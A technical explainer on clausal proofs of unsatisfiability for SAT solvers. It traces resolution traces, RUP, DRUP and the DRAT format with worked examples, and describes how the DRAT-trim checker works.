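# Clausal proofs of unsatisfiability: the DRAT, LRAT and FRAT formats

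## How SAT solvers reach the answer "unsatisfiable"

The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) asks whether a formula built from true-or-false variables has a solution, meaning a choice of values that makes the whole formula true. A SAT solver is a program that tries to find a solution or establish that none exists. Intel and Microsoft use solvers to verify hardware and software, and mathematicians use them on hard combinatorial problems, as Heule notes in *Proofs of Unsatisfiability* (2016). In verification, engineers usually write a formula whose solutions are the ways a design can go wrong, so "unsatisfiable" means that the design can't go wrong in any of those ways. A solver that wrongly gives this answer lets a faulty design through. DRAT, LRAT and FRAT are file formats for recording the reasoning behind an "unsatisfiable" answer so that a separate and much simpler program can check it.

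### Clauses and the DIMACS format

Solvers take their input in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is an "or" of literals, and a CNF formula is an "and" of clauses. A solution must make at least one literal in every clause true.

The usual file format for CNF is DIMACS, which writes variables as positive whole numbers and marks negation with a minus sign. A header gives the number of variables and clauses, and each clause ends with a 0. Heule (2016), in *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker*, uses an example small enough to work through by hand. Its header is `p cnf 4 8`, for four variables and eight clauses:

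| Clause | DIMACS line | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `1 2 -3 0` | x1 or x2 or not x3 |
| 2 | `-1 -2 3 0` | not x1 or not x2 or x3 |
| 3 | `2 3 -4 0` | x2 or x3 or not x4 |
| 4 | `-2 -3 4 0` | not x2 or not x3 or x4 |
| 5 | `-1 -3 -4 0` | not x1 or not x3 or not x4 |
| 6 | `1 3 4 0` | x1 or x3 or x4 |
| 7 | `-1 2 4 0` | not x1 or x2 or x4 |
| 8 | `1 -2 -4 0` | x1 or not x2 or not x4 |

This formula has no solution, and it is small enough to show that by counting. Four variables allow 16 assignments. Each clause rules out exactly two of them: clause 1, for example, excludes the assignments where x1 and x2 are false and x3 is true, whatever x4 is. Any two of the clauses contain some variable with opposite signs, so they never exclude the same assignment. Eight times two is sixteen, and nothing is left over. (Delete any one clause and exactly two solutions appear.)

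Counting stops working very quickly. A formula with 300 variables has about 10^90 assignments, and solvers now handle some formulas with millions of variables.

### Propagation, resolution and learning

Most of a solver's work is unit propagation. When all literals of a clause but one are false, the solver sets the remaining literal to true, because the clause can't be satisfied otherwise. This may leave another clause with only one unassigned literal, so the solver repeats the step until nothing changes or it reaches a conflict, which is a clause whose literals are all false.

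The other ingredient is the resolution rule, which takes one clause that contains x and another that contains not x, and forms a new clause from all their other literals. The new clause follows from the original two because x can make only one of them true, so at least one of the remaining literals in the other must be true. In the example, clauses 4 and 5 contain x4 with opposite signs, and resolving them gives `-1 -2 -3`.

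Modern solvers combine these in an algorithm called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses a value for some variable, propagates, guesses again, and turns each conflict into a new clause. Suppose it starts on the example by guessing that x1 is true. Nothing follows yet, because clauses 2, 5 and 7 still have two open literals each. It then guesses that x2 is true. Now clause 2 forces x3 to be true and clause 5 forces x4 to be false, which makes every literal of clause 4 false, and this is a conflict.

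Solvers of the 1960s would simply switch the last guess. A CDCL solver works out which guesses were to blame, starting from the false clause and resolving backwards through the clauses that forced the values, latest first:

- Clause 5 had forced x4, so the solver resolves clause 4 with clause 5 and gets `-1 -2 -3`.
- Clause 2 had forced x3, so it resolves that result with clause 2 and gets `-1 -2`.

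Only one literal of `-1 -2` now depends on the latest guess, so the solver stops there. It adds `-1 -2` to the formula as a learned clause, which prevents x1 and x2 from both being true. Then it undoes the guess about x2 but keeps the one about x1, and the learned clause forces x2 to be false.

The solver finishes after three more conflicts. With x1 true and x2 false, clause 7 forces x4 to be true, clause 5 forces x3 to be false, and clause 3 fails. The solver traces this conflict back and learns the one-literal clause `-1`, which fixes x1 as false. It then guesses that x2 is true. Propagation through clauses 8 and 6 makes clause 4 fail again, and the solver learns `-2`. The last conflict needs no guess, because clause 1 now makes x3 false, clause 6 makes x4 true, and clause 3 fails.

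In the pseudo-code in Biere's *Modern SAT Solvers (Part b)* (2012), the main loop returns "unsatisfiable" when a conflict occurs at decision level zero, where there are no guesses left to take back. In terms of resolution, this last conflict yields the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy because it has no literals.

In the example, the solver derives only four clauses: `-1 -2`, `-1`, `-2` and the empty clause. On real problems, it derives thousands of clauses per second and later deletes most of them to save memory (Fleury, 2024, *SAT solvers*). Each learned clause follows by resolution from clauses the solver already had. A log of the learned clauses is therefore nearly a proof, and a checker can confirm each clause by unit propagation alone (reverse unit propagation).

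### Inprocessing

A solver that only ran CDCL would be fairly easy to trust, but strong solvers also rewrite the formula, both before the search (preprocessing) and between stretches of it (inprocessing). Variable elimination, one of the most effective of these techniques, removes a variable x by adding all the clauses that resolution on x can produce and then deleting every clause that mentions x.

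In *Inprocessing Rules*, Järvisalo, Heule and Biere measured the gains from preprocessing and inprocessing by switching off parts of the 2011 competition version of the solver Lingeling. With a limit of 900 seconds per problem, the full solver solved 196 of the application problems from the 2009 competition. It solved 184 with preprocessing only, and 170 with neither. On the 2011 problems the differences were smaller, with 164, 159 and 156 solved.

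The difficulty is that many of these techniques preserve only the existence of a solution. The set of solutions may change along the way, and then two steps that are each harmless can be wrong in combination. Järvisalo and colleagues give a formula of five clauses:

(a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (¬a ∨ b) ∧ (a ∨ c) ∧ (¬c ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c)

The formula's only solution has a and b true and c false. A solver may set the last clause aside as redundant, since the other four are satisfiable too. It may then add the clause (c ∨ ¬b) based on those four alone, because they still have a solution with c true. But solvers often keep redundant clauses for propagation. If this solver keeps the last clause, it now holds one clause that requires c to be false and another that requires c to be true, and it will report "unsatisfiable" for a formula that has a solution.

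This mistake is realistic. An intermediate version of Lingeling checked added clauses only against the original clauses and ignored the learned ones. The developers found examples where that was wrong and changed the rule. The new rule was also wrong, but it stayed in the code for some months without causing any visible inconsistency. The developers give no case where it led to a wrong answer, and testing had not exposed the error. The amount of code that could contain such errors also grows every year. Pollitt, Fleury and colleagues (2026), in *CaDiCaL 3.0*, report that their solver CaDiCaL has 64,000 lines of C++, up from 46,000 in the previous major version, and that new inprocessing techniques account for much of the increase.

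### Wrong answers that nobody could see

A wrong "satisfiable" answer is easy to catch. The solver prints its assignment, and a simple program can check, in time linear in the size of the formula, that every clause contains a true literal. When a solver without proof logging answers "unsatisfiable", it prints only that answer, with no evidence to check.

The organisers of the SAT solver competition warned on their results site, SAT Competition's *SAT 2009 Competition* (2009), that only the "satisfiable" answers are guaranteed. For "unsatisfiable" answers, they checked only that no other solver had found a solution, and they called such answers "not reliable".

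In *Automated Testing and Debugging of SAT and QBF Solvers*, Brummayer, Lonsing and Biere (2010) tested competition solvers by fuzzing, which means running a program on many random inputs until something breaks. They wrote three generators, one of which builds a random logic circuit and translates it into clauses, and produced 10,000 formulas with each. Of the 13 solvers they tested from the 2007 competition, six were defective, and five of those reported "unsatisfiable" for formulas that have solutions. The five included PicoSAT, which had come second in the industrial category, and the multi-threaded solver MiraXTv3, whose answer to the same formula could change from run to run depending on how its threads were scheduled. Each generator needed only an hour or two.

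The solvers from 2009 did better. Three of the 16 that Brummayer and colleagues tested crashed or printed invalid solutions, but none answered "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" incorrectly. It is debatable how reassuring this is, because the formulas had to be easy enough to solve within 30 seconds, and when all solvers agreed on "unsatisfiable", the testers accepted the answer without further checks. They reasoned that all the solvers were very unlikely to make the same mistake. That is probably true for small random formulas, but comparing solvers doesn't help with a hard problem that only one of them can finish.

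### What a certificate costs

An "unsatisfiable" answer needs a certificate, which is output that lets another program confirm the answer. Writing the certificate must not slow the solver down much, or nobody will turn this feature on, and checking it must not take much longer than solving did. For DRAT, Heule adds that the certificate should be compact and that the format must be able to express every technique solvers use, including inprocessing.

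Some unsatisfiable formulas have no compact resolution proof. The classic example comes from the pigeonhole principle: n pigeons do not fit into n − 1 holes if each hole holds only one. A CNF formula can encode the opposite claim with one variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole. One clause per pigeon puts it in some hole, and for each hole and each pair of pigeons, a two-literal clause keeps them from sharing it. For ten pigeons, the formula has 90 variables and 415 clauses, which is tiny by the standards of the field.

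Haken (1985) proved in *The intractability of resolution* that the shortest resolution proofs for pigeonhole formulas grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the formula. Cook and Pitassi (1990) recount in *A Feasibly Constructive Lower Bound for Resolution Proofs* that later authors extended his techniques to get fully exponential bounds. Haken's theorem does not depend on any conjecture about how hard SAT is. Because plain CDCL derives everything by resolution, its running time on these formulas must also grow faster than any polynomial, however good its guesses are, and so must a full log of its reasoning.

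The theorem applies only to resolution, however. Haken also points out that the same formulas have polynomial-length proofs in extended resolution, which may introduce new variables as abbreviations. The minimum length of a certificate therefore depends on what its format allows as a single step.

Proof files can be enormous. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) mentions proofs with hundreds of millions of steps. The best-known large proof, for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, a question about colouring whole numbers with two colours, takes up 200 terabytes. Checking a proof therefore takes little computation only relative to the proof's length.

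### Verify the solver, or check the answer?

An alternative to these files is to prove the solver itself correct. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, can verify that the solver's code gives the right answer on every input, so individual answers need no certificate.

Fleury's IsaSAT is a fully verified CDCL solver. In 2021 it won the fixed-encoding race of the EDA Challenge, which the University of Twente (2021) reported as the first win by a formally verified solver against unverified ones. But IsaSAT was far behind on general problems, solving 137 from the 2021 SAT Competition while Kissat, the leading unverified solver, solved 283 (*IsaSAT Releases*). Philipp (2016), in *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Parallel SAT Solver Portfolios with Clause Sharing and Inprocessing*, had already found verified solvers "significantly slower" than the best ones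 written in C and C++.

According to the release notes, verification does not in itself make code slow, and the result is partly due to missing inprocessing. That seems fair, but verified solvers are still at a disadvantage, because someone has to prove each new technique correct before a verified solver can use it, and unverified solvers keep improving in the meantime. IsaSAT has since gained some inprocessing, but Fleury still describes full verification as time-consuming and the resulting solver as slower than the best ones.

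Checking each answer lets developers write the solver however they like. Even if the solver is full of bugs, a formula is unsatisfiable if its proof passes the check. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) puts checking time at roughly the same as solving time, and users have accepted this extra time. They then have to trust the checker instead of the solver, and checkers are simple enough that researchers have proved several of them correct.

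## Resolution traces and reverse unit propagation, 2003–2012

The most direct way to make an "unsatisfiable" answer checkable is to record the solver's resolution steps. Zhang and Malik did this for the solver zchaff in *Validating SAT Solvers Using an Independent Resolution-Based Checker* (2003). Their version of zchaff assigns a number to every clause. For each learned clause, it writes a line to a trace file with the clause's number and the numbers of the clauses used to derive it. At the end, it adds the clause that was falsified at decision level zero and the clauses that forced the variable assignments at that level. The trace omits the literals of learned clauses, so the checker rebuilds them by performing the resolutions. If it derives the empty clause, the formula is unsatisfiable.

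The change took fewer than twenty lines of C++ and slowed zchaff by 2 to 12 percent on twelve benchmark formulas. Checking was much faster than solving. On the hardest formula, which came from microprocessor verification, zchaff ran for almost four hours and the checker for 11 minutes.

Memory was the bigger problem. Zhang and Malik wrote a fast checker that worked back from the final conflict and rebuilt only the clauses it needed. But it had to hold the whole trace in memory, and hit the 800 MB limit on the two hardest formulas. Their other checker read the trace in order and dropped each clause after its last use. It took about twice as long but finished all twelve formulas.

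### What a resolution proof records

TraceCheck, which Sinz and Biere introduced in 2006, is a more readable format that also includes the literals. Its developers used it mainly for regression tests of their solvers, according to the project page, *TraceCheck*. Each line has the clause's number, its literals, a 0, the numbers of the clauses it comes from (its antecedents), and another 0. In the eight-clause example from the previous section, a solver could derive the clause `2 4` (x2 or x4) and log it as

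`9 2 4 0 1 6 7 0`

Resolving clause 1 with clause 6 gives `1 2 4`, and resolving that with clause 7 removes x1 and leaves `2 4`. If the checker instead resolves 6 with 7 first and then brings in clause 1, it ends up with `1 2 4`, because the last step puts x1 back. TraceCheck lets the solver list the antecedents in any order and sorts them itself.

Resolving on variables in a bad order can make a proof much larger. When deriving the final empty clause, a 2004 version of zchaff's checker, which was the current release for more than two years, resolved on the variable with the largest number instead of the one assigned last. Van Gelder's *Producing and Verifying Extremely Large Propositional Refutations* (2012) constructs conflicts on which this rule needs exponentially many resolutions. The rule also produced oversized proofs on ordinary benchmarks, one of which shrank from 2.75 billion literals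 to 5 million after Van Gelder corrected the order.

Van Gelder's own format is the most explicit, because it includes the result of every resolution. He wanted a checker so simple that people could trust it after reading the code, and with this format a program can check each step in isolation. But the proofs were very long, typically with about 20 times as many numbers as a plain list of the learned clauses and 100 times as many as zchaff's traces. The largest proof he checked took up 1,611 GB. Checking it took 166 minutes of processor time but six days in all, because the file was on a network disk.

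Resolution proofs were also awkward for solver authors. In *Bridging the Gap Between Easy Generation and Efficient Verification of Unsatisfiability Proofs*, Heule, Hunt and Wetzler knew of only four solvers that could write them, all in different formats. Each clause needs a number that stays the same for the whole run, but some solvers don't number their clauses or change the numbers when they reorganise memory. Solvers also shorten learned clauses before storing them, and removing each literal can require many extra resolutions, which the solver has to identify and put in order. Heule, Hunt and Wetzler's *Trimming while Checking Clausal Proofs* reports that keeping track of all this increased the memory use of the solver PicoSAT by a factor of 100 on several formulas.

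### Logging only the learned clauses

In *Verification of Proofs of Unsatisfiability for CNF Formulas*, presented at the same 2003 conference as Zhang and Malik's work, Goldberg and Novikov proposed leaving out the derivations. Their solver BerkMin wrote each learned clause to disk, which took about 10 percent of its running time. To test a clause, the checker sets all its literals to false and runs unit propagation on the original formula together with the clauses learned earlier. If this produces a conflict, the clause is correct.

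Van Gelder named the test reverse unit propagation (RUP). A clause C with literals l₁, …, lₖ is a RUP clause with respect to a formula F if unit propagation reaches a conflict when the unit clauses ¬l₁, …, ¬lₖ are added to F. A RUP proof of unsatisfiability is a list of clauses, called lemmas, that ends with the empty clause. Each lemma must be a RUP clause with respect to F and the lemmas before it. Lemmas don't have to come from conflicts, so a preprocessor can log its steps in the same way.

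**A RUP clause follows from the formula.** Suppose some assignment satisfies F but makes C false. Then it makes ¬l₁, …, ¬lₖ true. Unit propagation sets a further literal to true only when all other literals in some clause of F are false. The assignment satisfies that clause, so it must make the same literal true. It therefore agrees with every propagation step, including the last, where all literals of some clause are false. This contradicts the assumption that it satisfies F, so no such assignment exists. Each lemma in a RUP proof thus follows from F and the earlier lemmas, and hence from F alone. If the empty clause follows from F, then F has no solution.

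**Every clause that a CDCL solver learns is a RUP clause.** Suppose the solver learns a clause C by tracing a conflict back from a false clause D. Let p₁, …, pₘ be the forced literals it resolves on, in order, starting with the most recently forced, and let R₁, …, Rₘ be the clauses that forced them. Each Rᵢ contains pᵢ and some literals that were already false. Each of these false literals either remains in C or is the negation of some pⱼ with j > i and is removed when the solver resolves on pⱼ.

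Assume that all literals of C are false. No resolution comes after the one with Rₘ, so all literals of Rₘ except pₘ are in C, and unit propagation makes pₘ true. Then pₘ₋₁ is the only literal of Rₘ₋₁ that isn't false, so propagation makes it true as well, and so on back to p₁. Every literal of D is then false, which is a conflict. The checker may propagate in a different order and reach another conflict first, but the order doesn't affect whether propagation ends in a conflict.

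Goldberg and Novikov stated this result without proving it, and Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal later published a proof. Van Gelder points out that the result also covers clauses that the solver has shortened. The log can pass even if the solver has a bug, for instance if it reached a correct clause by a wrong argument. This is harmless because the clause still follows.

A solver that starts on the example by guessing that x2 and then x4 are false will learn `2 4`, `2`, `4` and finally the empty clause. Its whole RUP proof is four short lines: `2 4 0`, `2 0`, `4 0` and `0`. The checker works through them as follows:

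| Lemma | Assumption | Propagation | False clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| `2 4` | x2 and x4 are false | clause 7 makes x1 false, clause 6 makes x3 true | clause 1 |
| `2` | x2 is false | lemma `2 4` makes x4 true, clause 3 makes x3 true, clause 1 makes x1 true | clause 5 |
| `4` | x4 is false | lemma `2` makes x2 true, clause 4 makes x3 false, clause 6 makes x1 true | clause 2 |
| empty | none | lemmas `2` and `4` make x2 and x4 true, clause 8 makes x1 true, clause 2 makes x3 true | clause 5 |

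How much space a list of learned clauses saves depends on what it is compared with. For a large hardware problem, Goldberg and Novikov estimated that a resolution proof would have at least 4.6 billion steps, while the learned clauses had 336 million literals. The explicit proofs Van Gelder made with zchaff were about 100 times smaller than Goldberg and Novikov's estimates. On most formulas, zchaff's bare traces were smaller than its lists of learned clauses, but with the solver Booleforce, the clause list was about a tenth the size of the TraceCheck file. The stronger argument for RUP is that it is easy to add to a solver, since the solver only has to print clauses it stores anyway.

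Haken proved that pigeonhole formulas have no short resolution proofs, and they have no short RUP proofs either. Heule and Biere note in *Satisfiability Solvers* that one can turn the check of a RUP clause into a chain of resolutions no longer than the number of variables, so a short RUP proof would give a fairly short resolution proof.

### Forward and backward checking

A forward checker tests the lemmas in the order the solver learned them. This method is simple, and checking can begin while the solver is still running. But a solver can't predict which clauses will be useful, and many lemmas contribute nothing to deriving the empty clause.

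Goldberg and Novikov therefore checked the list from the end. Their checker marks the clauses that produce the final contradiction. It then moves backward through the proof, testing each marked lemma and marking the clauses used in that test. It skips unmarked lemmas.

In the example, the empty clause depends on `2` and `4`, lemma `4` depends on `2`, and `2` depends on `2 4`, so the checker has to test everything. Suppose the solver had also logged `1 3` just before the empty clause. This is a valid RUP clause, but a backward checker would skip it because the final propagation doesn't use it. Once x2 and x4 are true, clause 8 makes x1 true, which satisfies `1 3`.

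On Goldberg and Novikov's benchmarks, the share of lemmas that needed testing ranged from 34 to 94 percent, and checking typically took two to three times as long as solving. The marks also show which original clauses the proof needs. These clauses are an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formula that has no solution on its own. For one microprocessor formula with 195,000 clauses, the core contained 21.5 percent of them.

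Backward checking also has drawbacks. The checker has to trace each conflict back to the clauses that caused it, which makes the program more complicated and harder to trust. It must also wait for the solver to finish, and if it can skip only a few lemmas, it may be slower than a forward checker. Ten years after the original proposal, Heule and colleagues knew of no available implementation and wrote one called DRUP-trim.

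### Why checking was slow

A RUP proof doesn't list the clauses needed to derive each learned clause (its antecedents), so the checker has to search for them. Van Gelder measured the effect by expanding the same proofs for twelve industrial formulas into explicit resolution steps with two programs. Tracecheck, which had the antecedents, took 44 minutes for all twelve. His own program, rupToRes, which had only the learned clauses, took 2,735 minutes and ran out of memory on one.

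The search can also find much longer derivations. rupToRes produced the record-breaking 1,611 GB proof from a RUP file of about 51 MB, while tracecheck, which had the antecedents, expanded the same proof to only 27 GB. Part of the difference arose because rupToRes was an unoptimised prototype and tracecheck was tuned to the solver, but most of the larger proof's size seems to have been due to the missing antecedents.

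The checker's list of clauses also never gets shorter. A solver regularly deletes learned clauses to keep propagation fast, but a RUP proof records only additions, so the checker has to search through every lemma added so far. For large proofs, Heule and colleagues put checking time at ten to a hundred times the solving time.

### Adding deletions: DRUP

In 2013, Heule, Hunt and Wetzler introduced DRUP (delete reverse unit propagation), which lets the solver log its deletions too. A deletion line starts with `d` and repeats the literals of the clause. In the example, once the solver has learned `2`, it no longer needs any of the longer clauses that contain x2:

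```
2 4 0
2 0
d 2 4 0
d 1 2 -3 0
d 2 3 -4 0
d -1 2 4 0
4 0
0
```

The checker can then test `4` and the empty clause with only five of the original clauses in its list. A wrong deletion can make the checker reject an otherwise valid proof, but it can't make the checker accept a refutation of a satisfiable formula, because a lemma that follows from some of the clauses also follows from all of them.

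For Glucose 2.1, the winner of the 2012 SAT Challenge, the change consisted of two short loops, one to print each clause the solver learns and one to print each clause it removes. Heule and colleagues then compared forward checking with and without the deletions. These are five of their 18 medium-to-hard formulas, with times in seconds:

| Formula | Lemmas | Solving | Checking without deletions | Checking with deletions |
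|---|---|---|---|---|
| eq.atree.11 | 3,289,000 | 467 | 26,453 | 1,412 |
| aes-bottom13 | 3,403,000 | 403 | 9,613 | 875 |
| AProVE07-27 | 2,741,000 | 401 | 12,098 | 1,175 |
| gus-md5-10 | 1,406,000 | 1,860 | 6,422 | 1,503 |
| gus-md5-08 | 102,000 | 177 | 157 | 127 |

Deletions matter most for proofs with millions of lemmas and make little difference for the short proof in the last row. With deletions, checking took on average about twice as long as solving. Van Gelder's method of expanding the proof into resolution steps exceeded the 100 GB storage limit on seven of the 18 formulas.

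The deletion lines roughly double the size of the proof file. For the measurements, a small converter replaced them with time stamps marking when each clause expires, and the result was only about 10 percent larger than plain RUP. The checker had fewer than 200 lines of C. It still had to search for the clauses that propagate, and Heule and colleagues found that checking a TraceCheck proof was about four times faster.

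DRUP also covers much of preprocessing. Variable elimination, for example, adds clauses derived by resolution, which are therefore RUP clauses. But some techniques add clauses that don't follow from the formula. Bounded variable addition replaces a group of clauses with a smaller group that uses a new variable. A RUP checker rejects the new clauses because they restrict a variable that does not occur in the formula, and so are not implied by it.

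## The DRAT format and how it is checked, from 2012

Wetzler, Heule and Hunt, in *Mechanical Verification of SAT Refutations with Extended Resolution*, list three techniques besides bounded variable addition that add clauses a RUP checker rejects: extended resolution, extended learning and blocked clause addition. DRAT, the format that replaced DRUP, covers all four with a more permissive rule. A new clause may rule out some of the formula's solutions, as long as it doesn't rule out all of them.

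### New variables and blocked clauses

Extended resolution lets a proof introduce a new variable as an abbreviation. Suppose a and b occur in the formula and x does not. To make x stand for "a and b", the proof adds three clauses:

(x ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b) ∧ (¬x ∨ a) ∧ (¬x ∨ b)

The first clause forces x to be true when a and b are both true. The other two force a and b to be true when x is. Adding these clauses cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, because x can take the right value whatever a and b are. But a RUP checker rejects them because x is new to the formula. Such abbreviations make short proofs of the pigeonhole formulas possible, and Wetzler and colleagues credit those proofs to Cook.

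Blocked clauses are a more general case. A clause C is blocked on its literal l if every clause that contains ¬l also contains some other literal whose negation is in C. Resolving C with any of those clauses on l then gives a tautology, a clause that contains both a variable and its negation. All three clauses of the definition above are blocked if the proof adds them in that order. When it adds the first, no clause contains ¬x, so there is nothing to resolve with. When it adds (¬x ∨ a), the only clause that contains x is (x ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b), and resolving the two gives a clause that contains both a and ¬a. The same reasoning applies to (¬x ∨ b), with b in place of a.

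Solvers now rely more on such techniques. Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues report in *Incremental Inprocessing Rules beyond Resolution* that most inprocessing removes clauses, but that adding them has recently brought significant performance gains.

### The RAT condition

In 2012, Järvisalo, Heule and Biere compared fifteen conditions, each testable in polynomial time, under which a solver can safely add a clause. The most general is the resolution asymmetric tautology, or RAT. "Asymmetric tautology" is their name for a RUP clause. In 2013, Heule, Hunt and Wetzler built a proof format on RAT in *Verifying Refutations with Extended Resolution*. DRAT combines RAT with the deletions of DRUP.

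Let C be a clause, l one of its literals and F a formula. C is a RAT clause on l with respect to F if, for every clause D in F that contains ¬l, the clause C ∪ (D \ {¬l}) is a RUP clause with respect to F.

The literal l is the pivot. The clause to test is the resolvent of C and D on l, plus l itself, which gives unit propagation one more assumption. Tautologies pass immediately, because assuming that all their literals are false is already a contradiction. Every blocked clause is therefore RAT. Every RUP clause except the empty clause is also RAT, because adding literals to a RUP clause only adds assumptions, and the conflict remains.

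**Adding a RAT clause keeps a satisfiable formula satisfiable.** Suppose some assignment satisfies F. If it also satisfies C, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise it makes every literal of C false, including l. Flipping only the value of l gives an assignment that satisfies C, and the only clauses of F this could have made false are those that contain ¬l.

Let D be a clause of F that contains ¬l. The clause C ∪ (D \ {¬l}) is RUP, so it follows from F, and the old assignment satisfies it. The old assignment made all of C false, so the true literal comes from D \ {¬l}. This literal isn't l, which was false, and it isn't ¬l. Flipping l therefore leaves it true, and D still holds. The new assignment satisfies F and C.

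The last lemma of a refutation is the empty clause, which has no literal on which it could be RAT, so it must be RUP. If every earlier step preserves satisfiability and the final formula is unsatisfiable, the original formula is unsatisfiable too.

The proof also shows that adding a RAT lemma can eliminate some of the original solutions, since the flip may replace one solution by another. Bryant and colleagues point out that no assignment to the original variables is lost when the pivot belongs to a new variable.

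RAT makes the proof system much more powerful. *Frying the Egg, Roasting the Chicken* (Altmanninger and Rebola-Pardo, 2020) states that DRAT is as powerful as extended resolution and that nobody has found a family of formulas that provably needs long DRAT proofs.

### The example in three lemmas

The RUP proof of the eight-clause example in the previous section had four lemmas. The University of Texas at Austin's *DRAT-trim* page gives a DRAT proof of the same example with three lemmas: `-1`, then `2`, then the empty clause.

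The lemma `-1` is not RUP. Assuming that x1 is true leaves clauses 2, 5 and 7 with two open literals each, so nothing propagates. (Strictly speaking, `-1` does follow from the formula, because an unsatisfiable formula implies every clause. But unit propagation doesn't find that out.)

It is RAT, however. The clauses that contain x1 are 1, 6 and 8, so the checker makes three tests:

| Clause D | Clause to test | Assumption | Propagation | False clause |
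|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: `1 2 -3` | `-1 2 -3` | x1 true, x2 false, x3 true | clause 5 makes x4 false | clause 7 |
| 6: `1 3 4` | `-1 3 4` | x1 true, x3 and x4 false | clause 7 makes x2 true | clause 2 |
| 8: `1 -2 -4` | `-1 -2 -4` | x1, x2 and x4 true | clause 2 makes x3 true | clause 5 |

With `-1` in the formula, the other two lemmas are ordinary RUP clauses. For `2`, the checker assumes that x2 is false. Since x1 is already false, clause 1 makes x3 false and clause 6 then makes x4 true, which leaves clause 3 false. For the empty clause, x1 is false and x2 is true from the start. Clause 8 makes x4 false and clause 6 then makes x3 true, which leaves clause 4 false.

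The three tests for `-1` use only clauses 2, 5 and 7, so the lemma would pass even without clause 3. The formula would then have two solutions, both with x2 and x3 false and x4 true, differing only in x1. The lemma `-1` would not follow from this formula, because it rules out the solution where x1 is true, but flipping x1 in that solution gives the other one, which satisfies the lemma.

Bounded variable addition shows why the definition requires RUP clauses rather than tautologies. The University of Texas page has a formula in which six clauses pair each of x1, x2 and x3 with each of x4 and x5: `1 4`, `1 5`, `2 4` and so on. The solver can replace these six with five clauses that use a new variable x6, namely `6 1`, `6 2`, `6 3`, `-6 4` and `-6 5`. The first three pass because no clause contains ¬x6 yet. The checker then has to combine `-6 4` with each of the first three. Combining it with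 `6 1` gives `-6 4 1`, which is not a tautology but is RUP because it contains the old clause `1 4`. The other combinations work in the same way, and the proof can then delete the six old clauses.

Replacing six clauses with five is a small gain, but the same method reduces the 100 clauses that pair each of ten variables with each of ten others to 20.

### Why deletion affects correctness

Leaving extra clauses undeleted in a DRUP proof only slows the checker down, because a lemma that is RUP with respect to some set of clauses is also RUP with respect to any larger set. A RAT lemma may stop being RAT when a clause is added, because the new clause may contain the negated pivot, and the lemma then has to pass another test. *Two Flavors of DRAT* (Rebola-Pardo and Biere, 2019) gives the smallest possible example, in which the one-literal clause x is RAT with respect to the empty formula but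 not with respect to a formula that contains ¬x.

In the example without clause 3, the lemma `-1` is RAT, and so is `1`, by three similar tests against clauses 2, 5 and 7. A proof can add either lemma but not both, since adding both would refute a formula that has two solutions. The definition of RAT prevents this. Once `1` is in the formula, the test for `-1` must include it as another clause that contains x1, and combining the two gives `-1` again, which isn't RUP.

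If the proof deletes `1` first, `-1` passes again. Deletions need no justification in DRAT, because removing a clause can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. But a later lemma may pass only if a clause has been deleted, so the checker's list of clauses has to match the solver's fairly closely.

This is also why DRAT counts copies of a clause. Some inprocessing techniques log a series of auxiliary lemmas and delete them after deriving the target clause. One of these lemmas may already be in the formula. If the checker kept only one copy, the deletion would remove the original clause too, unless the solver looked up every auxiliary lemma before logging it. Checkers therefore treat the formula as a multiset, in which each addition inserts one copy and each deletion removes one.

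### Text and binary files

A DRAT text file looks like a DRUP file. The only new convention is that the first literal of an added clause is the pivot. A checker tries RUP first, so older proofs remain valid. SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014) describes DRAT as backwards compatible with both RUP and DRUP. Heule adds that a clause may not contain the same literal twice or a variable together with its negation. He also notes that DRAT-trim prints a warning and skips the deletion if the clause to be deleted isn't there, and that it ignores everything after the empty clause.

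During the 2014 competition, a few runs produced text proofs of more than 100 GB, the local storage limit. SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020) gives this as the organisers' reason for supporting a binary version of the format.

In the binary format, the literal for variable n becomes the number 2n if it is positive and 2n + 1 if it is negated. The solver splits this number into groups of seven bits and writes one group per byte, lowest group first. The eighth bit of each byte is 1 if the number continues in the next byte and 0 otherwise. A step begins with the letter `a` or `d` (61 or 64 in hexadecimal) and ends with a zero byte, which can't occur inside a literal.

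| Text | Binary, in hexadecimal |
|---|---|
| `-1 0` | `61 03 00` |
| `2 0` | `61 04 00` |
| `0` | `61 00` |
| `d -63 -8193 0` | `64 7f 83 80 01 00` |
| `129 -8191 0` | `61 82 02 ff 7f 00` |

The first three rows are the proof from the example. The last two are Heule's illustration, which takes 26 bytes as text and 12 in binary. The literal −8193 becomes 16,387, which takes three bytes because it equals 3 + 0 × 128 + 1 × 16,384. Heule estimates that binary files are about a third the size of text files.

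### How DRAT-trim works

The standard checker is DRAT-trim (Wetzler, Heule and Hunt, 2014), the successor to DRUP-trim. According to Rebola-Pardo and Biere, it is 1,600 lines of C. It goes through the proof twice.

In **the forward pass**, DRAT-trim reads the proof from the beginning, adding and deleting clauses without checking them. It maintains a stack of all the literals that unit propagation can derive from the current clauses, and stores with each literal the clause that forced it, called its reason. It stops at the first conflict and discards the rest of the proof.

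In the three-lemma proof, the lemma `-1` puts "x1 false" on the stack, and no other assignment follows from it. After the lemma `2`, the checker adds "x2 true", "x4 false" and "x3 true", which makes clause 4 false. DRAT-trim marks the clauses that led to this conflict, namely 4, 6, 8 and the lemmas `-1` and `2`.

**The backward pass** tests only marked lemmas, from last to first, as in Goldberg and Novikov's method. As it goes, it restores deleted clauses and removes added ones, along with the literals those added clauses put on the stack. Unlike their method, it also checks whether a lemma that fails the RUP test is a RAT clause on its first literal.

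In the example, the checker tests the lemma `2` first. Once it has removed this lemma, only "x1 false" remains on the stack, and the test marks clauses 1 and 3. The next lemma, `-1`, fails the RUP test but passes the RAT test. This marks clauses 2, 5 and 7, so all eight clauses now have marks.

Because the stack only grew in the forward pass, the checker can return to any earlier state by removing literals from the top. Each test starts from the literals already on the stack, so the checker doesn't have to repeat those propagations for every lemma.

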